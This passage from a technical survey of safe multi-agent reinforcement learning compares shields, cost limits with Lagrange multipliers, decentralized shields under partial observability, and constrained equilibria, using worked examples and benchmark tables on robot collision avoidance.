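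A likely reason is that these agents use no information about each other. Suppose an agent has to pass through a narrow cell to reach its target, and it collides there on one trip in ten. With a penalty of 30, it loses 3 points per trip on average, so a reward of 100 still makes the trip worthwhile. With a penalty of 2,000, it loses 200 points per trip on average and does better to stay away. It cannot learn to enter only when the cell is free, because it does not know where the other agent is. A shield has this information and blocks the move only when the other agent is in the way.

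CQ-learning did better because it takes the other agent into account where conflicts arise. Its collisions fell quickly once there was a modest penalty, but not to zero. The experiment covers two simple learning methods with short training, so it does not show that penalties would fail with a stronger learner. The result fits the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that a penalty can make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. It also shows that a larger penalty can keep the agents from completing their original task.

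### More than two agents

In the second set of tests, four agents moved through an open area toward assigned targets. The researchers rounded all positions to steps of 0.1 to turn the map into a grid, and each shield covered a block of 5 by 5 steps. The agents earned more the closer they were to their targets and lost 1 point for a collision. They learned by MADDPG, a neural network method in which each agent also learns to predict what the others will do. A central shield was not feasible for four agents, so the tests compared factored shields with no shield.

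Over 20,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in a task called cross (about one collision per 97 episodes) and 14,419 times in one called antipodal (about seven per ten episodes). The shielded agents never collided. They earned rewards similar to those of the unshielded agents in the cross task, but lower rewards in the antipodal task. One reason may be that the penalty for a collision was only 1 point, so an agent could gain by taking the direct route through the others.

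Xiao and colleagues later tested factored shields with four agents on grid maps, using CQ-learning and five runs per experiment. The shields again prevented every collision, but the agents took more steps to reach their targets than agents whose shields merged when the agents came close to each other. Factored shields also failed in an environment with continuous movement and no outer boundary, because the designer cannot compute shields in advance for an unlimited area.

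In the 2024 dissertation *Safe Sequential Decision Making in Uncertain Environments*, ElSayed-Aly writes that the factored shields scale better but the central shield stays closer to the best policy.

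## Training agents under cost limits (2020 onward)

Unlike the shields described so far, a cost limit needs no model before training begins, which helps when nobody can write a reliable one. But the learner has to cause some harm to find out which behavior to avoid.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual framework for cost limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman studied in the 1990s. A single learner maximizes its expected return J_R(π) over the policies π whose expected total cost J_C(π) is at most a limit d. The cost is usually discounted like the return.

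Many methods turn this into an ordinary learning problem by making the learner pay for its costs. It maximizes

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of learning, the program changes the price to

max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the expected cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

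Suppose a delivery robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1. Its expected return is 10x − 5x², it causes an average of x collisions per episode, and the limit is 0.1. With a penalty of λ per collision, the best speed is 1 − λ/10, or 0 if λ exceeds 10. The table shows the first rounds with η = 5, assuming the robot finds the best speed for the current penalty each time.

| Round | Price λ | Speed | Collisions per episode | Return |
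|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 7.88 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 8.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.44 |

The penalty weight approaches 9, at which the robot drives at a speed of 0.1 and just meets the cost limit, but every policy before that point exceeds the limit.

A larger step size does not help. With η = 20, the penalty per collision jumps to 18 after the first round, and the robot stands still for five rounds while the penalty falls. The penalty then alternates forever between 8, where the robot has twice the permitted number of collisions, and 10, where it does not move. The two policies meet the limit exactly on average, but the designer wanted neither of them.

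With the multiplier, the designer does not have to guess the right penalty, but the multiplier is still a penalty. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that independent learners kept colliding at every penalty tested, and a self-adjusting penalty gives such agents no more information about each other. With several agents, even the best multiplier can lead to a policy that breaks the limit, as Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) prove with a two-agent example in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*.

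### What a limit on the average permits

A limit of 0.1 collisions per episode allows 2,000 collisions in 20,000 episodes. In the cross task of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, four unshielded agents collided about 207 times in 20,000 episodes, so they would have met this limit without any safety method. The limit is also met equally by one collision in each of 2,000 episodes and by 100 collisions in each of 20 episodes.

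Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as about 0.007 of a collision. An agent could have about 15 collisions around that point in every episode and still meet a limit of 0.1 discounted collisions.

The rule behind a shield is much stricter than a limit on average cost. Adalat and colleagues count a policy as safe only if every run it can produce obeys the rule, so a policy that causes one collision in a billion episodes fails. The two standards agree only when the limit is zero, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if harm has probability zero.

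Shoham and Tennenholtz valued social laws partly because they let an agent rule out some of what its neighbors might do. But if a neighbor only has to meet a cost limit, an agent at an intersection cannot rule out a collision on any particular crossing.

### Peak limits and average limits

A designer can set a peak limit on the cost at each step as well as an average limit on the expected total cost. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) concludes that a learner will inevitably break the peak limit during learning if it does not know in advance which actions break it.

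Work with several learners began with limits on average cost. *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020) trains agents to regulate the voltage in a power grid. It models the problem as a constrained Markov game, in which each agent maximizes its own expected return subject to its own limit on expected cost.

CMIX (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) handles both peak and average limits for agents that share a reward. It extends QMIX, which learns a value function for each agent and combines them so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore choose its own best action without communicating, and the combined choices are also best for the team. To handle peak limits, CMIX changes the reward to account for violations. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*,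 object that this cannot rigorously guarantee safety during training.

*DePAint* (2023) enforces the peak limit through the average one. Both limits are minimum levels of a useful quantity, such as service quality. Whenever this quantity falls below its per-step minimum, the program subtracts a large number M from the long-term total, so that the total also misses its target. M must exceed the largest possible surplus over the target. If totals can reach 100 and the target is 60, M must be more than 40.

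This works for a violation that is certain to happen, but the limit still applies to an average. With a penalty of M = 41, a policy that otherwise scores 100 and breaks the peak limit once in half of its episodes averages 79.5, well above the target. Ruling out rarer violations requires a much larger M, and very large penalties make learning noisy, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated for car accidents.

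### Updating the agents in turn

Gu and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the limits, not only the final one. In their model, the agents share one reward, but each agent has its own cost signals and limits, and its costs depend only on the state and its own action. At the doorway, such a cost cannot reflect the collision at the moment both agents choose to enter. The environment has to record the collision in the next state, where the agents incur the cost.

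Their method updates the agents one after another because simultaneous updates can undo each other. Suppose the team earns 1 when exactly one agent goes through the doorway and 0 otherwise, and each agent currently enters with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.32. Entering earns an agent 0.8 on average, since the other usually waits, while waiting earns 0.2. If both agents switch to always entering at the same time, they block each other every time and the reward drops to 0. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2 recalculates and finds that waiting now earns 1 and entering earns 0. It waits, and the reward rises to 1.

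An action's advantage is its gain over the current average. Agent 1's advantage from entering is 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. Agent 2's advantage from waiting, given that agent 1 enters, is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The sum, 0.68, is the gain of the two actions together. This identity holds for any number of agents, so if each agent in turn makes a change with a positive expected advantage, the estimated gains add up instead of cancelling.

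For the costs, Gu and colleagues prove a bound. If all agents move from the joint policy π to π′, then the expected cost of agent i satisfies

Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) + Lᵢ + νᵢ(D₁ + … + Dₙ).

Lᵢ is the estimated effect of agent i's own change. D_h is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between agent h's old and new policies, which measures how far its action probabilities have moved. The factor νᵢ is 4γA/(1−γ)², where A is the largest absolute value of agent i's cost advantage.

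In each round, the agents update in a random order. Each agent looks for the policy that most improves the team's reward, minus a penalty for large policy changes. The policy must keep the bound on the agent's own cost under its limit and use no more than the slack left in the other agents' limits. By induction, every joint policy in the sequence meets all limits in expectation, and the reward never falls.

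The proof requires the agents to start from a safe policy, because otherwise there is no slack to share. Sharing slack also makes the agents cautious. If agent 2's cost is already at its limit, no agent that updates before agent 2 in that round can change its policy.

### From the proof to the program

With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the factor ν is 39,600. If an agent has a slack of 0.1 and its own policy change does not affect its cost, the divergence summed over all agents can be at most 0.0000025. Under this restriction, training would hardly change the policies.

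MACPO, the program that Gu and colleagues run, therefore relaxes the procedure. It drops the terms with ν and caps each agent's divergence at a fixed value, averaging over the visited states instead of taking the worst one. In experiments with simulated walking robots, the cap was 0.0065, about 2,600 times the figure above. The program also replaces the reward and the costs with straight-line approximations around the current policy, and estimates both from samples. If the resulting policy breaks a limit, a recovery step lowers the cost and ignores the reward. The theorem does not cover these changes, so it explains why MACPO might work but does not guarantee that a trained network meets its limits.

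MAPPO-Lagrangian, developed alongside MACPO, adds costs to MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimization for several agents. As in MACPO, the agents update in turn, but multipliers replace the hard constraints. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian is easy to implement and needs less computing time than MACPO on most hard tasks, but gives no hard guarantee.

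The pseudocode resets each multiplier to 0 whenever an agent begins its update, then takes five steps at a rate of 0.001, so the multiplier probably stays close to zero. The experimental settings include a coefficient of 0.78, which may be the starting value the experiments actually used. If so, the method behaves much like one with a fixed penalty.

### Costs and rewards on benchmarks

Gu and colleagues built their own test tasks from simulated robots in which different agents control different limbs. In the ant tasks, an agent incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which the robot is within 1.8 meters of a wall or has toppled over. The limits on total cost were low, for example 0.2 for one robot and 5 for another. Over five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started with unsafe policies and soon brought the cost close to zero, whereas three methods without cost limits kept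 violating the safety constraints. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. Neither earned more on any task than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in turn.

The early violations were to be expected, because the theorem requires a safe start. The results look less uniform on the researchers' code page, *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, which labels a MAPPO-Lagrangian demonstration on one ant task unsafe and a MACPO demonstration safe. A journal version of the work followed in 2023.

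In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) compared these programs with their own method, also called Co2PO. Each agent predicts whether it will soon incur a cost. If the predicted risk is high, it writes a short message to a shared memory about its position, its intention and whether it will yield. Other agents read the messages most relevant to them. The table gives averages over a group of tasks in which simulated robots must run at a target velocity, with three training runs per task. "Return within budget" is the best return among the tested policies that met the cost limit.

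| Method | Highest cost in tests during training | Final cost | Early return | Return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 855 | 525 | 1,023 | 866 |
| HAPPO (no limit) | 792 | 536 | 1,124 | 1,023 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.5 | 881 | 1,593 |
| MACPO | 79 | 6.9 | 622 | 738 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 12.3 | 1,221 | 1,709 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian kept its cost closer to zero than MACPO and earned more than twice the reward, although MACPO has the stronger theory. Co2PO earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its highest cost during training was more than 100 times as large. Patel and Truong deliberately allow these violations so that the agents can explore. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on real machines, and a score that counts only the policies within budget does not show how much the methods differ in violations during training.

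The same paper also tests navigation tasks in which agents share a crowded space, but it reports the results inconsistently. According to the text, no method met the cost limit within the training time, yet a table lists returns within budget for all five methods. At best, these tasks are much harder than running at a set speed.

### Which agent pays for a joint violation

Some costs are sums of the agents' individual contributions, so each agent can be assigned its own share. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), each building's agent in a district chooses how much electricity to draw from the grid and how much from the building's battery, and the total average draw must stay below a threshold. The agents coordinate on this shared limit through a consensus procedure, and each agent separately handles a limit that ensures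 its own building's demand is met in the long run.

When three robots push a load together and it hits an obstacle, the cost does not divide this way. Giving all three the same penalty punishes a robot that was steering the load around the obstacle as much as one that was pushing the load into it. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) propose dividing the cost according to each robot's influence.

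Their cost counts only the worst violation of an episode. If the load intrudes into the safety margin around an obstacle by 3, then 2, then 5 centimeters, the costs at the three steps are 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the worst intrusion. The program then differentiates through the simulated physics to calculate how strongly each robot's action at each step affected the smallest clearance in the episode. If the sensitivities of three robots at the third step are 6, 3 and 1, the program assigns them 60%, 30% and 10% of that step's cost. It multiplies these shares by the number of robots, so their individual costs are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average 2. The multiplier still responds to the undivided cost.

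These are the results over six training runs with one obstacle in the way. The equal-shares row shows results for the same kind of cost, divided evenly.

| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided all violations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Equal shares | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| Shares by influence | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

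When the penalty was split equally, the robots mostly kept the load away from the obstacle but almost never delivered it, much as the masks kept agents safe by letting neither through the doorway. Splitting the penalty by influence helped a great deal, but the load still broke the clearance rule in 18% of runs. With three obstacles, it did so in 83% of runs. The method's safe-delivery rate there was 3.5%, against 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a difference within the spread between training runs.

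The benefit does not extend to every task. In a traffic simulation where six regions send cars through a shared center, the method almost never overloaded the center and completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But equal shares completed 79% as many, with hardly more overload. The gain over the older methods therefore came from the new way of measuring cost, not from dividing it.

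Zheng and colleagues point out that their shares reflect only the size of an agent's influence, not its direction. A robot that pushes hard to move the load away from the obstacle can therefore bear most of the cost. The method also needs a differentiable simulator, or many extra simulations to estimate the derivatives, which removes part of the advantage that cost limits have over shields.

In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the rule that updates the multiplier, even when the task and the limit stayed the same. In the traffic task with equal shares, a fixed step size kept the center below its limit almost all the time. With Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each step according to recent gradients, the center was overloaded as often as with no limit. In a navigation task where four agents had to stay within communication range, 90% of runs using the fixed step with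 a per-step cost had no violations, but only 13% reached the goal. With Adam, 12% had no violations and 61% reached the goal.

### Aiming at zero violations

A cost limit of zero would hold an agent to the same standard as a shield, but the multiplier could then never fall. Costs are never negative, so J_C − 0 is never negative either, and the multiplier rises whenever exploration causes an accident. If the delivery robot causes 0.01 collisions per episode through random actions alone, the multiplier rises by 0.05 per round with η = 5, and by 50 over 1,000 rounds. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that policy updates grow with the multiplier, which makes training unstable.

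Their method, Def-MARL, removes the multiplier. Let J(π) be what the task costs under policy π, for example its duration, and let h(π) be the worst violation at any time, which is positive if the policy is unsafe. The program introduces a budget z for the task and, for each budget, looks for the policy that minimizes

max{h(π), J(π) − z}.

It then finds the smallest z for which this minimum is zero or less. Suppose a direct route takes 8 seconds but comes 0.3 meters too close to a wall, so h = 0.3, and a detour takes 12 seconds and stays 0.2 meters clear, so h = −0.2. With a budget of z = 10, the direct route scores 0.3 and the detour scores 2. Both are above zero, so the budget is too small. With a budget of z = 12, the detour scores 0 and is the solution. Because the program subtracts z instead of multiplying by it, a large z does not make the updates larger.

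The group's worst violation is the largest of its agents' worst violations. Each agent can estimate its own from what it observes, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the agents can find the right budget in a distributed way while they run. They report that the method, tested on eight simulated tasks with the same settings throughout, was as safe as the most cautious older method and performed as well as the most aggressive one. On small drones, it completed two cooperative tasks with no failures or safety violations, while controllers that plan ahead with a model got stuck or behaved unsafely.

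The exact solution to their problem has no violations, but a trained network only approximates it, and the drone tests cover only the situations the drones encountered. A shield would still have to check each action to rule out violations in other situations.

The agents in all these benchmarks also learned in simulators, where a collision does no damage. A simulator is a model too, but it is easier to obtain than a shield's model because it only has to produce typical outcomes, while a shield's model has to include every possible outcome. For a team that must learn on real machines, the cost limit gives no protection in the first episodes, when the penalty on cost is still low and the agents know least.

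## Splitting a joint shield into one mask per agent (2022 onward)

A central shield like the one ElSayed-Aly and colleagues designed does not suit robots that cannot communicate at every step. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) describes a program that coordinates the agents in advance by splitting a finished central shield into a separate shield for each agent. The agents do not need to communicate after that.

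### Why a central shield needs communication

As at the doorway, an agent's safe choice may depend on what the others choose. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. With two agents, both or neither must pick it, and they have to agree which before they act.

A less obvious reason is that the shield has memory. The shield for the hot-water tank, for example, had to remember when the valve last changed. Suppose several agents each control a valve. They can see the water coming out of every valve but not the valves' settings, and an open valve sometimes lets nothing through. An agent that sees no water from a neighbor's valve cannot tell whether the neighbor closed it. The central shield's next state may depend on whether it did, and that state determines which actions are safe at the next step.

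Separate shields therefore need two properties. Melcer and colleagues call a shield Cartesian if it permits every combination of actions from the agents' individual lists, so that each agent can choose freely from its own. They call it unambiguous if each agent can work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did.

### Growing the lists from one safe joint action

Melcer and colleagues first compute a central shield instead of building the separate shields from scratch, because no algorithm can solve some closely related problems in general. If no central shield exists, no set of separate shields can enforce the rule either. If one exists, they can always split it by fixing a single safe joint action in advance for every situation, but this leaves the agents nothing to learn.

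The program starts from such a fixed choice and loosens it. For each combination of a shield state and a label (the safety-relevant information that all agents can see, such as their relative positions), it picks any safe joint action and gives each agent a list containing only its own part of that action. It then considers each agent's remaining actions in turn. To decide whether agent i may also have action b, it forms every joint action in which agent i plays b and the others play anything on their current lists. It adds b to agent i's list only if the central shield permits all of these joint actions and they keep the next shield state recognizable.

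For the second condition, the program records which shield state each possible next label stands for. In the paper's worked example, two agents have three actions each, and after a few steps the program has recorded that label L1 means state 2 and label L3 means state 3. It then checks an action of agent 2 that is safe but can lead to state 4, where the agents might also see L1 or L3. An agent that saw L1 would no longer know whether the shield was in state 2 or state 4, so the program rejects the action. Each agent ends up with two of its three actions.

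Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce everything the central shield enforces and always leave at least one joint action. This holds because the program adds an action to a list only if the central shield still permits every combination of listed actions. The proof assumes that the central shield is correct, that every agent sees the label and keeps to its list, and that the environment never makes an agent's actions unavailable. If the central shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, the split shield is as permissive as any shield of this kind can be.

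Splitting the shield takes little computation, because the running time grows linearly with the number of combinations of shield states and labels. But the program needs the central shield as input, so the method removes communication at run time without making the design-time computation any easier.

### Which safe actions the split loses

In the doorway example, where only (1,1) is unsafe, the result depends on the starting action and sometimes on the order in which the program processes the agents.

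| Starting action | First agent considered | List for agent 1 | List for agent 2 | Safe joint action lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Agent 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | (0,1) |
| (0,0) | Agent 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | Either | 0, 1 | 0 | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | Either | 0 | 0, 1 | (1,0) |

The program always loses exactly one safe joint action, the least that any split can lose. It outputs one of the two social laws described earlier, with one agent bound and the other free. Melcer and colleagues say the free agent has "right of way". The other agent must allow for anything the free agent may do, but the free agent must always leave it a safe action.

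The program assigns the right of way without using the reward, so it may restrict the wrong agent. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the agents at each step of the computation. This stops the same agent from always coming first, but it does not make the rewarded action more likely to remain allowed.

An unlucky starting action can exclude even more safe joint actions. Suppose each agent can choose 0, 1 or 2, and the only safe pairs are (2,2) and the four combinations of 0 and 1. If the program starts from (2,2), allowing any other action creates an unsafe pair, so the agents are left with one joint action instead of four. Yang and Yoshida avoid this by choosing the rectangle that contains the most joint actions. Size is still an imperfect guide because, as Adalat and colleagues point out, long lists can keep many actions of little value and leave out the coordinated ones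 that earn the most reward. Agents can recover some of the lost actions by making promises to each other, as a later section explains.

### The cost on the grid maps

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the four maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used, again with two agents. Computing the central shield took about five minutes and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Of the 25 joint actions, the central shield permitted 23.30 on average and the split shield 22.07.

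This loss of about 5% understates the effect where agents meet, because the average includes states in which the agents are too far apart to collide and both shields permit everything. The split shield blocked 72% more joint actions than the central shield, an average of 2.93 compared with 1.70. The extra restrictions fall in states where the agents are close together, because the split shield lets at most one of them move into a contested area.

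The researchers trained independent Q-learners for 2.5 million steps, with ten runs per setting. Agents with either shield never collided. Unshielded agents collided about 12 times per 100 test episodes on the ISR map with fixed starting positions, and fewer than five times in every other setting. Returns were similar in most settings, but on the Pentagon map the split shield averaged 82.0 with fixed starts and 80.3 with random ones, against 89.0 and 88.4 for the central shield. The split shield's results also varied much more between runs on that map, which may mean that a few runs went badly while the rest lost little.

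In another task, two particles with momentum had to reach a position relative to each other without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart. When the agents saw only their relative position and started from random positions, they earned 80.5 with the split shield, 70.8 with the central shield and 33.2 with none. The unshielded agents broke the rule about 116 times per 100 episodes. They chose their actions from the current position alone, while the shields could infer the momentum from how the positions changed.

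Surprisingly, the split shield did better than the central one, even though the central one permits more. Melcer and colleagues later suggested that this is because a central shield may accept an agent's action at one moment and overrule it at the next, depending on a choice by the other agent that the first cannot see. To the learner, the environment then seems to keep changing. A split shield always treats the same action the same way for a given observation. Nobody has tested this explanation separately.

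Any error in the central shield also carries over to the separate ones. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their environment models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

### Agents that see different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to see the same label, so it doesn't work for robots that each see only their own surroundings. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. Each agent determines its allowed actions from its own observation. Since one observation can match several states, the agent can take only actions that are allowed in all of them.

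This can leave an agent with an empty list. For example, suppose agents on a 3-by-3 grid see only the neighboring cells, and agent 1 is in the top left corner and sees nobody. If agent 2 is in the top right or bottom left corner, the two must not both move into the cell between them. In each case, the designer can restrict either agent. If the designer restricts agent 1 in both cases, agent 1 must move down when agent 2 is in the top right corner and right when agent 2 is in the bottom left. Agent 1 cannot tell which case it is in, so no action is safe in both. Any other choice of whom to restrict leaves agent 1 at least one safe action.

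A bad choice of split reduces reward in the doorway example, but when one agent sees more than another, it can mean that there is no shield at all. In an example from the 2024 paper, both agents must pick the same action in state s₀ and opposite actions in state s₁, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 would have to respond differently in the two states, which it cannot do. If the designer fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can adapt, so the agent that has the information must be the one to adapt.

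The choices in different states affect each other, so the program has to make them together. With two possible splits in each of 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Melcer and colleagues therefore write the problem as a set of true-or-false conditions for a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying all the conditions or proves that none exist. The conditions are that every state has one chosen split, that any action the split forbids an agent is missing from that agent's list for every observation possible in that state, and that no list is empty.

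The program always finishes, but it can report failure when a shield does exist, because it searches only for shields that use the current observation or a fixed number of earlier ones. No algorithm can decide whether a shield exists for agents with unlimited memory. The designer still learns of the failure before any agent moves.

### What memory adds

Melcer and colleagues tested how much earlier observations help in a task they call Flashlight. Two agents move on a grid, must take a step every turn, and can see only adjacent cells. Each can switch on a light that shows the other agent within five cells for one step and then has to recharge. Memory helps because if the light shows the other agent five cells away, the two cannot meet in the next two steps. Choosing each state's split arbitrarily produced no shield for this task, but the SAT solver found one even without memory.

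The table gives discounted returns, averaged over ten runs, on a 6-by-6 grid with random starting positions. The numbers in brackets are violations per 100 test episodes. Agents with shields had no violations.

| Recharge time | Split shield, current observation only | With one earlier observation | With two earlier observations | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
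| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The split shield has to forbid more the longer the agents go without light. At a recharge time of 6, the shielded agents scored about 20 points lower than the unshielded ones, even when their shields used two earlier observations. The unshielded agents broke the rule about once in 18 episodes. On a 10-by-10 grid with fixed starting positions and a recharge time of 2 or 3, agents whose shields had no memory scored −49.0 in every run, about what agents earn if they lose 1 point per step and never arrive.

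More memory also requires more computation. On the smaller grid, the SAT problem had about 15,000 variables without memory, 603,000 with one earlier observation and 25.8 million with two. The time needed to split the shield rose from under 0.1 seconds to 273 seconds.

Memory is unnecessary if the confusion does no harm. On the four maps, the program needed no history when agents could see each other only within two cells, because agents further apart than that cannot collide on the next step and may take any action. Unshielded agents did badly in this setting, breaking the rule about 113 times per 100 episodes on the ISR map with random starts.

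### Blind agents and a timetable

Yang and Yoshida consider two agents whose observations never change, so a mask based on the current observation would give each agent the same allowed actions at every step. They call it impossible to build a shield from such observations alone. The claim makes sense if the shield must also let the agents reach their targets, but it is too strong if the shield only has to prevent collisions, because a mask that makes both agents stand still does that.

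Their solution is a timetable. Agent 1 moves down twice and then stays there. Agent 2 waits one step, moves right twice and then stays there. Both arrive without colliding, and each only has to count its own steps. Like taking turns at the doorway, the timetable is a social law that depends on the time.

To produce such shields, the designer writes a plan in a small formal language. The plan lists sets of safe states that the system must pass through in order, and it can branch on the current state or repeat. The program turns the plan into a global machine that reads the true state and outputs a list of actions for each agent. It then builds a local machine for each agent. The local machine cannot read the true state, so it tracks every state the global machine could be in. At each step, it rules out the states that do not fit the new observation and computes which states can follow from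 the rest. The agent may take only the actions that are on its list in every remaining case.

There can be very many of these sets, since even ten states have 1,023 non-empty subsets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes the same problem for a single agent, where the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of observations that look alike.

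A local machine also keeps following the plan for as long as its observations are consistent with it. If the true state departs from the plan, the global machine enters a failure state, but a local machine leaves the failure state out of its set of possible states unless no other state remains. If a wheel slips and agent 2 falls a step behind, both blind agents continue with the timetable. Yang and Yoshida checked their example with PRISM, a program that calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of an event over all the choices that agents can make. The probability of a collision was zero, but this holds only if the model describes every possible movement.

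### Lost actions, lack of progress and no safe action

The same method produced the cautious and permissive shields whose two-agent results appeared earlier. The cautious shield requires only that the next state be safe, so its lists must work in every safe state at once. The permissive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations. The table adds results for three agents and for shorter ranges of sight, again on 4-by-4 grids with agents that chose at random from their lists. The last column is the remainder, assuming no run counts in two columns.

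| Agents | Range of sight | Shield | Collision | No safe action to offer | All reached their targets | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% | 38.0% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
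| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

Splitting a shield can rule out joint actions, prevent progress or leave agents with no safe action, and one of these losses can be large while another is small. The timetable for the blind agents allows only one joint action at each step, yet both agents always arrive. The cautious shield never runs out of safe actions, but almost no run makes progress, which a count of violations would not show.

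The permissive shield gets more agents to their targets but can leave an agent with no allowed action. With three agents, this happened in 41.4% of runs when they could see one cell away and in 2.2% when they could see two. An agent that sees little has to account for many possible states, and there may be no action that the shield allows in all of them. The collision column is zero in all these cases, but a real robot would need a fallback for when it has no allowed action. PRISM can calculate the worst-case probability of such a failure in advance.

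Random choices are a poor guide to what trained agents would do, so Yang and Yoshida also trained Q-learners on 3-by-3 grids with two agents. Neither shield allowed a collision. The agents reached their targets most often with the permissive shield, whether it was used during training or added only afterwards. Learners with the cautious shield did only slightly better than agents that chose at random among the moves it allows, because training cannot restore the moves it forbids.

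In larger tasks, separate masks may not exist. Adalat and colleagues found none that met the safety rule in three of their six test environments, including a simulated warehouse, because each mask had to allow for whatever the other agents might do. Melcer and colleagues' method requires less of each mask, since each agent relies on the others to follow theirs, but it must start from a central shield. For two agents on the grid maps, that shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed the duplicate and unreachable ones.

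## Equilibria among learners that share a constraint (2022 onward)

A split shield determines in advance which agent gives way. When agents have different owners and each learns to maximize its own reward, there may be no one with the authority to decide this. The agents may still share a limit, such as the capacity of a power line. Game theory describes which joint choices are stable. Researchers first designed algorithms to find these choices in single-state games and then, mostly since 2022, in Markov games.

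### Sharing one unit of capacity

In a generalized Nash equilibrium, the agents' joint choice meets the constraints, and no agent can do better by switching alone to another choice that is allowed given what the others do. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the choices open to one agent do not depend on what the others do. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) traces the idea to Debreu, who proved in 1952 that such equilibria exist if every agent has some allowed choice whatever the others do. Rosen's 1965 theorem covers the case in which all agents face the same constraint. It does not need Debreu's condition, but it requires the set of allowed joint choices to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only allowed choices. Both theorems also restrict how an agent's gain may depend on its own choice.

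Suppose two agents draw amounts x₁ and x₂ from a resource with one unit of capacity, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and each gains 2x − x² from its own amount x. This gain rises until x reaches 1, so each agent takes whatever the other leaves. If agent 2 takes 0.2, agent 1 does best by taking 0.8, and agent 2 then cannot take more than 0.2. The split (0.8, 0.2) is therefore an equilibrium, and so is every other split that uses the whole capacity.

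The equilibria differ in the marginal value of capacity to each agent, which is the agent's Lagrange multiplier, here 2 − 2x.

| Split | Gain of agent 1 | Gain of agent 2 | Total gain | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.32 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 2 |

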